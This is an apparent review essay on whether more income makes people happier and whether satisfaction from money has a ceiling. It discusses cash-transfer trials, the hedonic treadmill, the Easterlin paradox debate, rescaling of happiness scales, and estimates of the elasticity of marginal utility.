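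### Monthly payments

A monthly payment is more like a pay rise than a windfall is, and two recent trials of such payments have had conflicting results. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the health results of the larger trial, run by the American non-profit OpenResearch. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 received $1,000 a month, while 2,000 others received $50. The larger payments greatly reduced stress and made it easier to afford enough food, but these improvements were short-lived. They did not improve mental health after the first year, and by the second year Miller and colleagues could rule out even very small gains.

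The German trial found large gains in well-being that lasted after the payments ended. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, studied 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years from spring 2021, and about 1,580 who did not. All were aged 21 to 40, lived alone when the trial began and had modest incomes, which the payments raised by 46 to 110 per cent. The payments raised life satisfaction by 0.43 standard deviations, mental health by 0.31 and the sense of purpose in life by 0.25. A March 2026 update of the paper adds surveys taken after the payments ended. On an index that combines the three measures, recipients were 0.38 standard deviations ahead of the control group during the programme, 0.33 six months after it ended and 0.36 after eighteen months.

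Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. With 107 recipients, the German estimates have a margin of error of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, but even the low end of the range for mental health is above 0.1, while the American results rule out any effect larger than 0.028. Diminishing marginal utility doesn't explain it either, since the American participants were poorer and should have gained more.

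Bohmann and colleagues point out that the American payments went to households with three members on average, so each person had less extra money and less say over how to spend it. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net. Either difference could matter, but neither trial varied them, so these explanations remain guesses. Participants also knew whether they had won the payments, and over two million people had applied, so some of the gap might reflect disappointment among the controls. Bohmann and colleagues checked for this and consider it unlikely.

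Results from trials in poorer countries are closer to the German result than to the American one. In Malawi, where a government programme pays very poor households, *Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) found that carers in those households were more satisfied with their lives after a year of payments. *Does money buy happiness?* (2018) followed women in a Zambian trial for longer and found that the share who said they were happy was 7.5 to 10 percentage points higher in communities with payments, both three and four years after the trial started.

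### The hedonic treadmill

A theory that Brickman and the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1971 could explain the result for lottery winners. They argued that people judge their circumstances against what they are used to, so good fortune soon feels normal. Psychologists call this the hedonic treadmill, because people keep moving without getting any happier. The theory implies that people adapt completely to good fortune.

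A simple formula shows what the theory predicts:

satisfaction = a × (log₂ income − k × log₂ reference income)

Here a is the immediate gain from a doubling of income, and reference income is the income a person is used to, which gradually catches up with what they have. k measures how fully people adapt, from 0 for no adaptation to 1 for complete adaptation. If someone's income doubles and stays there, they gain a at first but keep only a × (1 − k) once they are used to it. If their income then falls back to where it started, they are worse off than when they began by k × a, because they still compare it with the higher income.

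If people adapt to extra money, any gain in satisfaction should shrink while they still have the money, and people who lose a payment they have grown used to should feel worse than people who never had it. Researchers can test both predictions.

The evidence mostly goes against the idea that life satisfaction returns completely to its earlier level after people gain money. Among Swedish lottery players who had won at least 11 years earlier, the effect of $100,000 on life satisfaction was 0.058 standard deviations, no smaller than in the sample as a whole. But nobody answered the survey in the first five years after winning, so the effect could have partly faded before then. The small effect on happiness might be what remains of a larger one, or money might never have changed daily feelings much.

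In Germany, recipients' well-being did not fall below the control group's when the payments stopped. This is strong evidence against complete adaptation, but not quite decisive, because recipients had saved about a third of the money and so had not fully returned to their old circumstances.

The American results are the best support for the hedonic treadmill, since the gains disappeared while the payments continued. But people's improved ability to afford food also faded, and getting used to money can't explain that as easily as it can explain the return of stress. Something in recipients' budgets, or in the lives of the control group, had probably changed as well.

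Satisfaction with money did fade in both Germany and Sweden. German recipients became less satisfied with their income over the three years, although the monthly payment stayed the same and their gain in general life satisfaction lasted. Swedish winners also became less satisfied with their finances over time, but they were gradually spending their prizes, so getting used to the money may not be the only reason.

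Such fading can keep people wanting more. In the extreme case of k = 1, a person whose income rises from $50,000 to $100,000 is exactly as satisfied as before once they are used to it. But a rise to $200,000 would still please them for a while, and a return to $50,000 would hurt. So at every income they have reason to seek more and to keep what they have, even though no rise makes them permanently more satisfied. If they don't foresee that the pleasure will fade, they may give up too many evenings to get the next rise.

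The German results suggest a milder version, in which people grow less content with their pay but the rest of their life stays better than before. Recipients slept longer and spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. Someone in that position may be as eager as before to ask for a raise, even though the last one had lasting benefits.

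## Do people become happier as their countries grow richer?

Economic growth raises most people's incomes together, so it may affect happiness differently from a lottery prize. Easterlin and O'Connor (2020) argue in *The Easterlin Paradox* that if everyone won the lottery, no one would be happier, because everyone's standard of comparison would rise too.

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin raised the possibility that people do not become happier as their countries grow richer. The modern form of the Easterlin paradox is that richer people and richer countries are happier at any one time, but countries whose incomes grow faster over the long run do not become happier faster. Happiness here means people's evaluation of their lives, and a country's income means its real GDP per head, which is output per person adjusted for inflation.

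According to the Easterlin paradox, the rate of economic growth does not predict which countries become happier. This is consistent with happiness changing over time, and it has risen over long periods in many countries and fallen in others.

In 1974, Easterlin had data over time only for the United States. He added other countries in 1995, and by 2010 he and his colleagues had included poorer countries and specified that the claim was about long-run trends. O'Connor acknowledges in a review, *The Easterlin Paradox* (August 2026), that the original version did not separate trends from short-run changes. A critic could object that the claim became narrower as contrary evidence appeared. O'Connor, who is a party to the dispute and wrote the 2020 paper with Easterlin, says Easterlin was already more interested in the long run in 1974.

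Most tests now use one of three sources. The World Values Survey and its European sister survey have the longest records for a wide range of countries. They began in 1981 and measure life satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 10. The Gallup World Poll covers the most countries but began only in 2005. It uses the 0-to-10 ladder that Kahneman and Deaton analysed. The Eurobarometer goes back to the early 1970s but covers only countries in the European Union.

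### How the test works

Easterlin and O'Connor first fit a straight line to each country's happiness scores over time. Its slope is the country's happiness trend, in points a year. They then calculate how fast the country's GDP per head grew over the same period. Finally, they fit a second line to the happiness trends and growth rates, with one observation per country. If faster growth makes people happier, this line should slope upward.

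The test needs long records because happiness and income rise and fall together in the short run. American happiness fell to its lowest recorded level in the recession of 2007–09 and improved as the economy recovered. A survey series that starts at the bottom of a recession and ends at the next peak will show both rising, even if happiness is no higher than at the previous peak. Easterlin and O'Connor therefore use only countries with at least 12 years of data.

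Easterlin and O'Connor's most disputed step is leaving 13 post-communist countries, including Romania, Slovenia and Ukraine, out of their main test. These countries' economies shrank severely after communism collapsed, and happiness probably fell too, but their surveys began near the bottom of the slump or later, so they show the recovery without the preceding decline. Easterlin and O'Connor keep ten other transition countries, such as Russia and Hungary, whose records cover most or all of the slump.

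The table shows the average yearly changes in each group in the World and European Values Surveys.

| Group | Countries | Growth in GDP per head (%) | Change in life satisfaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition, recovery only | 13 | 5.1 | 0.092 |
| Transition, including the slump | 10 | 2.9 | 0.036 |
| Less developed | 21 | 4.2 | 0.024 |
| Developed | 23 | 2.3 | 0.002 |

The 13 countries had both the fastest growth and the largest gains in satisfaction, so including them tilts the line upward. By the same reasoning, all 27 transition countries are excluded from the Gallup data, which start long after the slump. The next table shows how much the results depend on these exclusions. Its third column gives the increase in a country's yearly happiness trend associated with one more percentage point of annual growth.

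| Data | Countries | Extra points a year | Years to gain one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values surveys, without the 13 | 54 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Values surveys, all countries | 67 | 0.005 | 200 |
| Gallup, without transition countries | 96 | 0.002 | 500 |
| Gallup, all countries | 123 | 0.006 | about 170 |

The Gallup estimate for all countries differs significantly from zero, but the values-survey estimate for all countries does so only by a looser standard than researchers usually apply. Neither estimate that excludes some countries differs significantly from zero.

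Easterlin and O'Connor have a good argument for treating the 13 separately. Within this group, the countries that grew faster did not gain more happiness. The group gained about 0.135 points a year independently of growth, which suggests a shared cause, such as the end of the upheaval, in which people had lost guaranteed jobs, health care and education as well as income. The argument is weaker for the Gallup data, because by 2005 the slump was usually about a decade in the past, and growth that late is harder to dismiss as recovery. The result also depends on the minimum length of the records. When Easterlin and O'Connor accept ten years of Gallup data instead of twelve, the estimate without transition countries rises from 0.002 to 0.005 and becomes significant by the looser standard.

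### How slow is a century per point?

The largest estimate in the 2020 paper is 0.01, for the transition countries in the Gallup data. At that rate, a country that raised its annual growth by one percentage point would need 100 years to add one point of happiness. O'Connor cites the figure as evidence that growth has little effect.

The figure looks less small when compared with the differences between rich and poor countries. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, report that happiness across countries rises by about 0.6 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of income. An extra percentage point of growth for 100 years makes a country about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been, which is an increase of one unit. If happiness rose with income within a country as it does across countries, the extra growth would add 0.6 points in a century, or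 0.006 a year.

Easterlin and O'Connor's largest estimate is higher than this, and their two estimates for all countries are close to it. Only the estimates that exclude some countries are much lower, and those are imprecise, with margins of error from about −0.003 to 0.005 in the values surveys and from −0.004 to 0.008 in the Gallup data. The Gallup results are compatible with both no effect and the full effect that the gap between countries implies. The values surveys count narrowly against the full effect.

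The estimates are imprecise partly because the average country in the values surveys has only about five surveys. Pakistan has three, and its fitted trend implies that life satisfaction rose by an implausibly large three points or so between 2001 and 2018. Survey designs also changed. Some waves asked about financial satisfaction just before life satisfaction, which tends to lower the answers. Easterlin and O'Connor adjusted for such changes and found little difference in their results, but no adjustment can make up for having so few surveys.

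### The critics' case

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008, five years before their study of satiation points. Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox Again* gives a simple version of the argument. Rich countries are happier than poor ones, most likely because their people became more satisfied as their economies developed, though nobody has the centuries of survey data needed to check this.

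Easterlin and O'Connor reply that social policy, rather than income, may have made rich countries happier. The countries that industrialised first were also the first to adopt policies that protect workers and support the unemployed. Such policies do not require great wealth. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when its GDP per head was below $4,000 in 2011 dollars, and Costa Rica adopted similar policies in the 1940s at about $3,000. These facts make the explanation possible but do not establish it. Richer countries can also afford more generous benefits, so growth may account for some of the effect of social policy.

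Oparina and colleagues found that once they took account of health, social support and other social conditions, income no longer had a significant effect of its own in rich countries, either across countries or over time. In poor countries, more income went with more happiness in both comparisons, with or without these controls. Results for middle-income countries were mixed. Growth may pay for better health, and if so, holding health constant leaves part of the benefit of growth out of the estimate for rich countries. O'Connor, commenting on a 2024 version of this work, argues that its method measures short-run changes and so does not test the Easterlin paradox.

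Easterlin also disagrees with Stevenson and Wolfers about how long a period to study. In later work with Daniel Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers divided the Eurobarometer series into ten-year segments and found a positive link between growth and happiness. Easterlin and O'Connor reply that ten years is too short and that the link was not statistically significant. In *Paradox Lost?*, Easterlin argues more generally that mixing short expansions with long-term trends makes a flat trend appear to rise. Shorter segments give researchers more observations, but they can't show whether a gain lasts. Stefano Bartolini and Francesco Sarracino found that the link weakens as the period gets longer and is no longer significant over 15 years or more.

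The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven has criticised the Easterlin paradox since at least 1991. In 2014, he and Vergunst called it the "Easterlin Illusion" and argued that growth does go with greater happiness. Veenhoven tests whether income and happiness rise together within each country. O'Connor objects that GDP nearly always rises over the long run, so this test mostly measures whether happiness rose, whatever the cause. The objection is fair if the aim is to isolate the effect of growth. But Veenhoven's test is more relevant to satiation, because a country whose happiness keeps rising has not reached a limit, even if growth is not the reason.

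Kamilçelebi, Veenhoven and Burger (2026) try to reconcile the paradox in a book chapter covering 1946 to 2019. Separating the two questions removes much of the disagreement anyway, because happiness can rise in most growing countries without rising faster in those that grow faster. O'Connor himself writes that most countries in the 2020 analysis became happier over time. The two camps still disagree about whether growth caused the gains.

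People outside the original dispute also disagree. Plant (2022), in *Will faster economic growth make us happier?*, thinks Easterlin has the stronger argument. Founders Pledge's *Does economic growth meaningfully improve well being* disputes Plant's conclusion but agrees that extra income raises life satisfaction less than people might naively expect.

Evidence from individual countries gives each side some support. Easterlin and O'Connor point to China from 1990 to 2015, Japan from 1958 to 1987 and India in recent decades. All three economies grew very fast, but happiness did not rise in any of them. In Russia and South Africa, however, happiness rose with income. O'Connor calls these two likely exceptions, because Russia was leaving communism and South Africa had ended apartheid. That may be right, but similar reasoning applies to China, where Easterlin and O'Connor attribute the fall in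 happiness during the 1990s to unemployment and the loss of social protection. Job losses could have hidden a link between growth and happiness in China, just as political change could have produced one in Russia and South Africa.

### Does a 7 still mean the same thing?

The upper limit of the scale does not explain why average scores are flat today. At 0.6 points per unit of log income, a country averaging 7 would need to become almost 150 times richer to reach 10. The larger problem is that both sides treat a score of 7 as the same level of satisfaction in 1960 and 2010, but people may change what they mean by the numbers. The top of the ladder is "the best possible life for you", and that life may improve as a country develops.

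Psychologists call such a change rescaling. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, compare it with the hedonic treadmill. Let c be a person's circumstances, such as income, and let c̄ be the standard they compare it with. Let h be how satisfied they really are, and let f be the way they turn that feeling into a number. The two theories are then:

treadmill: reported score = f(h(c, c̄))

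rescaling: reported score = f(h(c), c̄)

On the treadmill, a higher standard makes people less satisfied. With rescaling, a higher standard leaves people just as satisfied, but they give that satisfaction a lower score. Either process can keep average reported satisfaction flat as incomes rise, so current scores alone cannot show which is happening.

Prati and Senik look for rescaling in people's memories. American polls from 1959 to 2008 asked people to place both their present life and their life five years earlier on the ladder. The calculation for the first interval goes as follows:

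1. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average.
2. In 1964, the average was 6.81, and people rated their lives of five years earlier at 5.92, well below the 6.58 that people had given at the time.
3. Part of this gap is faulty memory. Prati and Senik asked 1,647 Americans to rate their lives twice, two weeks apart, and at the second interview also to recall how they had stood two weeks before. The recalled scores were 0.12 points too low. Two weeks is too short for much rescaling, so Prati and Senik treat this as memory error and add 0.12 to the recalled score, which gives 6.04.
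4. They attribute the remaining gap of 0.54 to the scale. A life that people called 6.58 in 1959 had become a 6.04 by 1964.
5. If the whole scale moved up by 0.54, the 1964 average of 6.81 equals 7.35 on the 1959 scale. If the bottom stayed fixed and the scale stretched, it equals about 7.42.

Prati and Senik repeat this for each five-year period until 2008. Satisfaction roughly doubles if the scale moved up, and rises to about 2.5 times its 1959 level if the scale stretched. GDP per head nearly tripled over the same period, so most of the paradox disappears for the United States on either assumption. The multiples mean little, because zero on the ladder does not represent an absence of satisfaction.

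The method adds up many small corrections, so any error in the memory adjustment also accumulates. The gap between reported and recalled satisfaction averaged about 0.7 points per period. If faulty memory alone makes people underrate their lives of five years ago by that much, there is no rescaling left to correct. Prati and Senik assume instead that the memory error is the same after five years as after two weeks. To test whether memory errors grow with time, they asked people in Britain to recall their past income, and found similar errors after one and two years. This gives the assumption some support, but income is easier to remember than satisfaction, and the test covered two years rather than five. They also show that satisfaction still rises if the memory error is five times as large as they estimated.

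Easterlin explained the low recalled scores differently. He thought that people remember their old income but not how satisfied they were with it, and judge that income by today's standards. On his account, the treadmill causes the gap. Prati and Senik accept that no study has definitively separated the two theories and that both may be true. Their calculation of what happened to American satisfaction assumes that rescaling explains the gap.

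Other evidence strongly suggests that some rescaling occurs. Ukrainians gave about the same average score in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. It is more likely that the war had lowered their idea of the best possible life than that they were as satisfied as before. In France, 2020 appears to be one of the happiest years on record, despite lockdowns. With Prati and Senik's correction, satisfaction fell in both cases.

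They also asked 990 people in Britain directly whether they were more or less satisfied than a year earlier. The answers correlated at 0.34 with the change in reported scores and at 0.53 to 0.60 with the corrected change. This comparison is somewhat biased towards the correction, because people answered the direct question and recalled their past satisfaction in the same interview.

### Ranks and ladders

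Bond and Lang (2019) raise a more basic objection, that answers on a happiness scale only rank states of mind. An 8 is better than a 7, but the step from 7 to 8 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Comparing averages assumes that the steps are equal. Suppose everyone in a country answers 7 in one year, and twenty years later half answer 5 and half answer 9. The average is still 7, but the country has become happier if the step from 7 to 9 is larger than the step from 5 to 7, and less happy if it is smaller.

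Kaiser and Oswald's doubt about how quickly the benefit of cash gifts shrinks arises for the same reason. How much this problem matters for growth depends on how unequal the steps between people's actual answers are. Prati and Senik describe experiments in which people divide scales fairly evenly. For example, people asked to match ages to five labels from "young" to "old" chose intervals of about 15 years each. This makes extreme distortions less likely, but researchers can't check satisfaction against an outside measure, as they can check ages against a calendar.

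The wording of the question can also affect the link between happiness and income. Nilsson and colleagues (2024) found that the ladder question makes people think about power and wealth. O'Connor suggests that ladder scores may therefore track national income more closely than answers to ordinary life satisfaction questions do. If so, the weak trend in the Gallup data is more striking, because ladder scores should be more likely to rise with growth. Comparisons between countries based on the ladder, including Stevenson and Wolfers' comparison of 155 countries, would also partly measure people's perceptions of their own wealth.

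### What a flat trend implies about satiation

Even if growth adds nothing to reported happiness, satiation is a poor explanation. If people in rich countries had enough, growth should still make people in poor countries happier. Easterlin and O'Connor find no significant link in either group, and their estimate is smaller for poorer countries. Oparina and colleagues' results are closer to what satiation predicts, since income mattered in poor countries but had no separate effect in rich ones. However, the effect in rich countries disappeared only when they held constant some of the things that income may buy.

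Recessions are also hard to reconcile with satiation. People with more than enough should hardly notice a small loss of income, yet happiness falls when rich economies shrink. Easterlin and O'Connor's explanation is that people compare their income with other people's while incomes are rising, but with their own earlier peak when incomes fall, because they still have the mortgages and other debts they took on when they earned more. People with these debts need the money they have, even if getting it did not make them happier.

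Growth may also satisfy some wants while causing harm that offsets the gain. O'Connor lists pollution, crowded cities and weaker social ties as possible harms. In that case, average happiness would stay flat even though people still valued higher incomes.

If rescaling explains the flat trend, Americans kept becoming more satisfied even though their average survey answers stayed flat. In every American survey that Prati and Senik used, from 1959 to 2008, people on average rated their present lives higher than their lives five years earlier. If their satisfaction had stopped rising and they remembered correctly, the two ratings should have been the same.

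## How fast does an extra dollar lose its value, and is there a ceiling?

Under the isoelastic function, satisfaction has a ceiling only if η, the elasticity of marginal utility, is above 1. The same number determines how much more an extra dollar is worth to a poor household than to a rich one. If η = 1, an extra dollar is worth ten times as much to a household on $50,000 a year as to one on $500,000. If η = 1.26, it is worth 18 times as much, and if η = 1.61, about 41 times. Governments use such ratios to weigh benefits to the poor against costs to the rich, so economists have produced many estimates of η, mostly without any interest in whether wants have a limit.

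### How economists estimate η

The most direct method is to compare how people with different incomes answer happiness surveys, then find the value of η that best fits their answers. Researchers have to assume that each step on the happiness scale represents the same amount of utility.

Choices about risk provide indirect evidence of η. Suppose a coin toss will set someone's income at either $50,000 or $100,000, and they can swap the toss for a certain income. The lowest certain income they should accept is about $70,700 if η = 1, $66,700 if η = 2 and $58,600 if η = 5. Economists can similarly estimate η from what people pay for insurance. This assumes that people know the odds, and that they avoid risk only because a dollar matters less to them when they are richer.

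Most published estimates come from how people spread their spending over time. People who expect to be richer later have a reason to spend now, while interest gives them a reason to wait. A one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate should make their spending grow one point a year faster if η = 1, but only half a point faster if η = 2. Economists measure this response and take its reciprocal to estimate η. They assume that people plan rationally and can borrow freely, and that last year's spending does not affect how much people enjoy this year's.

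Tax schedules provide an estimate of η if governments want every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. If η = 1, equal sacrifice means that everyone pays the same percentage of their income. If η = 2 and a person on $50,000 pays 10 per cent, a person on $200,000 has to pay about 31 per cent to lose as much utility. The more steeply tax rates rise with income, the higher the η they imply. But legislators also want to avoid discouraging work and to please interest groups, so tax rates may not closely reflect how they think money affects well-being.

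### Estimates from happiness surveys

In *The marginal utility of income*, Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008) applied the happiness method to six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They studied people aged 30 to 55, whose income in a single year is a fair guide to what they usually earn, and adjusted for age, sex, education, marriage and work.

| Survey | Estimate of η | 95 per cent interval |
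|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (United States) | 1.20 | 0.91 to 1.48 |
| World Values Survey | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.45 |
| European Social Survey | 1.34 | 1.12 to 1.55 |
| European Quality of Life Survey | 1.19 | 0.87 to 1.52 |
| German Socio-Economic Panel | 1.26 | 0.90 to 1.63 |
| British Household Panel Survey | 1.30 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| All six combined | 1.26 | 1.16 to 1.37 |

The estimates are surprisingly close given how much the countries and questions differ. But four of the six surveys have intervals that include 1, so their results are consistent with a logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling. The intervals for the World Values Survey, the European Social Survey and the combined estimate exclude 1.

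Layard and colleagues also left out people in the top and bottom 5 per cent of incomes, because they suspected that many of these incomes were errors or came from unusual years. These people's data points did not follow the curve that fitted everyone else. Leaving them out is sensible for studying ordinary households, but it removes the data most useful for finding a ceiling.

Layard and colleagues also tested whether reluctance to give high scores, which worried Kaiser and Oswald, makes the curve look flatter than it is. If it does, happier people's answers should vary less from year to year, and they did. Stretching the top of the scale to even out the variation lowered the estimate only to 1.24. The correction is small because income changes people's scores so little. In the German survey, income has to quadruple to raise happiness by one point out of ten. The correction assumes that true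 happiness fluctuates equally for happy and unhappy people, which nobody can check directly.

### Pooling four decades of research

In a 2023 meta-analysis, Acland and Greenberg combined 1,711 estimates of how fast an extra dollar loses its value, drawn from 158 American and British studies. Their average, which gives more weight to precise studies, is 1.61, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.18 to 2.05. The great majority of the studies used spending over time.

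The interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual estimates vary far more. Among those based on spending over time, 14 per cent are negative, which would mean that an extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get richer, and 26 per cent are above 5. These extreme values arise partly because η is calculated as the reciprocal of the response of spending growth to interest rates. If spending growth rises by 0.6 points when interest rates rise by one point, η is about 1.7, but if measurement error lowers that response to 0.1, η comes out at 10.

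The average also depends on which studies are included. Studies based on spending over time average 1.7, while those based on demand for particular goods, usually food, average 1.2. Older studies average 1.9, and those since 2000 average only 1.1. Acland and Greenberg found that none of these differences was statistically significant when they analyzed all the features of the studies together. But if the newer studies are better, η is much closer to the threshold than the headline figure is.

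Journals may also prefer to publish large estimates. Acland and Greenberg looked for signs of this and thought a serious bias unlikely. But Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, found that publication bias had inflated a related set of results, 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate people's dislike of risk from their willingness to shift spending over time. The working-paper version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*, puts the corrected average at 1 in economics (a value of exactly 1 would mean no ceiling) and between 2 and 7 in finance.

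One line of evidence suggests that η is well below 1. Economists estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying, and a meta-analysis by Viscusi and Masters found that this amount rises by about 0.6 per cent when income rises by 1 per cent. The economist James Hammitt published a theoretical result in 2017 that η cannot be higher than this percentage. If both findings are right, η is at most about 0.6 and utility has no ceiling. Acland and Greenberg exclude this evidence because the theory ignores the strong emotions people feel about death. Their objection is reasonable, but the studies they kept also rely on very simplified accounts of how people think.

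### How far away would the ceiling be?

When η is above 1, the distance between a person's utility and the ceiling is c^(1−η)/(η−1), where c is consumption. Multiplying consumption by k multiplies this distance by k^(1−η). The share of all the remaining gain that the person has then reached is:

share reached = 1 − k^(1−η)

Starting income cancels out of the formula, so a tenfold rise closes the same share of the gap for a household on $20,000 as for one on $200,000. The table applies the formula to the two main estimates and to both ends of Acland and Greenberg's interval.

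| η | Tenfold rise | Hundredfold rise | Millionfold rise | Rise needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling | none is enough |
| 1.18 | 34% | 56% | 92% | about 360,000-fold |
| 1.26 | 45% | 70% | 97% | about 7,000-fold |
| 1.61 | 75% | 94% | 99.98% | about 44-fold |
| 2.05 | 91% | 99% | over 99.99% | about 9-fold |

At η = 1.61, a household that raises its consumption from $50,000 to $500,000 a year gets three quarters of all the benefit it could ever get from consuming more. At $5 million a year it would have 94 per cent, and another hundredfold rise could add no more than the remaining 6 per cent.

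At η = 1.26, the same household gets less than half of the possible gain at $500,000 a year and 70 per cent at $5 million. It would need $50 billion to reach 97 per cent. There is a ceiling under both estimates, but people who aren't billionaires can get close to it only under the higher one.

Acland and Greenberg describe their estimate as tightly bounded. That is fair for weighing costs and benefits among ordinary households, but the interval is extremely wide for judging how much is enough, since reaching nine tenths of the possible gain could take anywhere from nine to 360,000 times today's consumption.

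### Can behaviour reveal what money is worth?

*Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) argues that none of these methods can measure the marginal utility of income without strong assumptions. A utility function only ranks options, so any other function that keeps the same order describes the same choices.

The utility functions ln c and −1/c, where c is consumption, both rise whenever consumption rises, so they rank all risk-free amounts of consumption in the same way. But ln c grows without limit, while −1/c never exceeds zero. Someone who always takes $2 million over $1 million, and $1 million over $500,000, could have either function, so no number of such choices can show whether utility has a ceiling.

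Choices about risk depend on how large the gains and losses are, which seems to avoid this problem, but Hammitt replies that they reveal only how people rank gambles. One person may turn down a fair bet because extra money would add little to their well-being, and another because they dislike uncertainty itself, but both would buy the same insurance. Choices about spending over time are also ambiguous, since someone may prefer a steady standard of living for its own sake, and so are tax rates. A government may tax the rich heavily because it gives priority to people who are worse off, even if it thinks a dollar does the rich just as much good.

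The philosophers John Broome and Matthew Adler assume that people are neutral about risks to their well-being itself, so any reluctance to gamble with money must reflect the shrinking value of extra money. Under this assumption, insurance premiums do measure how well-being depends on income. Hammitt's point is that this conclusion depends on the assumption, which no observation of behaviour can confirm.

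The estimates suggest that attitudes to risk often reflect something other than how fast extra money loses its value. Layard and colleagues cite one study in which contestants on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* were close to neutral about risk, and another, of insurance purchases, that implied an η above 10. To explain why people hold bonds when shares return so much more, the standard model needs an η of 30 or higher. At η = 30, a 10 per cent pay rise would bring 94 per cent of the benefit that any further rise, however large, could bring. Nobody seems to think that money works like this, so something else, such as fear of losses, must account for much of the caution.

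Happiness surveys don't depend on choices, but Hammitt objects that they require people to use the scale in equal steps and in the same way as each other. He concludes that anyone who needs a value for η has to use judgement, which survey evidence can inform but cannot confirm or refute. This goes a little too far if it suggests that all values are equally credible. It is hard to believe that an extra $1,000 does as much good for someone on $500,000 as for someone on $5,000, and every method that gives a positive η implies that it does less. Choosing between 0.9 and 1.2 is harder. The choice determines whether there is a ceiling, but a modest change in the assumptions could move the estimate from one value to the other.

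The objection matters less for predicting which gambles people will accept, since it makes no difference whether they dislike risk or gain little from extra money. A person whose choices follow a bounded function will refuse some gambles however large the prize. But that prediction concerns prizes far larger than any in the choices economists have observed.

### Beyond the incomes people have

The estimates of η come from households with ordinary incomes, and curves that are hard to tell apart in that range can differ enormously outside it.

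The table shows three curves, each scaled to rise from 0 at an income of $20,000 to 100 at $200,000. One has η = 1 and another has η = 1.26. The last adds a small term to the η = 1.26 curve that is proportional to income and amounts to only 0.1 at $200,000.

| Yearly income | η = 1 | η = 1.26 | η = 1.26 with the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $63,000 | 50 | 57 | 57 |
| $200,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
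| $2 million | 200 | 155 | 156 |
| $200 million | 400 | 202 | 302 |
| $20 billion | 600 | 216 | 10,216 |
| Ceiling | none | 222 | none |

Between $20,000 and $200,000, the curves for η = 1 and η = 1.26 are never more than about 7.5 units apart. In the German survey, a tenfold difference in income goes with about 1.6 points of life satisfaction, so the largest gap would be just over a tenth of a point. Researchers can detect a gap that small only in very large samples, and only if errors in the scale or in reported incomes don't produce a similar bend.

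The extra term is impossible to detect in the survey, because at $200,000 it amounts to less than two thousandths of a point on the survey's scale. But it keeps growing while the rest of the curve levels off, and at $20 billion it accounts for almost all the utility. A satiation point would be just as easy to miss, because a curve could follow η = 1 exactly up to $200,000 and then go completely flat at an income nobody in the survey has reached.

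If η varies with income, only its value at very high incomes determines whether there is a ceiling. If η were 1.3 at incomes up to $10 million a year but 0.9 above that, there would be no ceiling. Evidence on whether η changes with income is mixed, even over the range that surveys cover. Stevenson and Wolfers found that the line relating life evaluation to log income gets steeper above $15,000, which suggests that η falls as income rises. Other research found that equal percentage gains matter less to the rich, which suggests that η rises.

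Acland and Greenberg don't rely on the formula at the extremes in their own applied work. At η = 1.61, a dollar for a household on $5,000 should count about 1,600 times as much as one for a household on $500,000, but they cap the ratio at ten to avoid controversy. Economists who hesitate to apply the formula at $500,000 have little reason to trust it at $50 billion.

### People with different curves

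A single η for everyone can also mislead. Layard and colleagues found similar values for men and women, younger and older people, and people with more and less education, but they point out that individuals within each group could still differ.

Such differences could make utility appear to have a ceiling when it has none. Suppose an extra dollar is worth the same today to two people, but one has η = 0.8 and the other has η = 1.6. The average value they get from an extra dollar falls at first as though η were 1.2, so a survey of both would suggest a ceiling. After a thousandfold rise in their incomes, however, an extra dollar is worth about 250 times as much to the person with the lower η. That person's utility has no ceiling, so the average of the two has none either. As a population grows richer, its total gains depend more on the people for whom an extra dollar loses value most slowly.

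The comparison depends on the assumption that a dollar is worth the same to both people today. Hammitt notes that when one person's curve bends more than another's at every income, their marginal utilities can be equal at no more than one income, and someone has to choose which one. If they were equal at the poverty line instead, the person with η = 0.8 would get more from an extra dollar at any higher income.

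### New things to buy

All the curves so far treat consumption as a single quantity, even though people in the future will be able to buy things that don't exist yet. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that new products can undermine the case for a ceiling. He imagines a medieval society whose only consumption good is the horse. Its economists would probably find that utility rises toward a limit as people get more horses. But a middle-class person today seems better off than anyone could be with a million horses and nothing else. Trammell supposes that everyone in the society gets the extra horses, to keep the pleasure of outranking others out of the comparison.

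In his model, utility from each product follows an isoelastic curve with η above 1, so each product has its own ceiling. A person divides their spending equally among L products, and the ceiling on their total utility is L/(η−1). If their consumption doubles and L stays the same, their utility moves closer to that ceiling. If both double, they consume the same amount of each product but twice as many products, so their utility and the ceiling both double. As long as the range of products keeps growing, utility has no permanent limit.

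Only products that differ enough from existing ones count toward L. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't raise the ceiling, because people could already buy two loaves. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) describes an economy that produces only food until someone invents the string quartet. No amount of food can replace the music, so total utility can rise above the limit for food alone.

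The model also affects how to read estimates of η. Most come from people's willingness to save even though they expect to be richer later, which seems to show that extra money will still matter to them. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper by Trammell that offers another explanation. The value of extra consumption may fall steeply at any one time, but people still save because there will be new products to buy.

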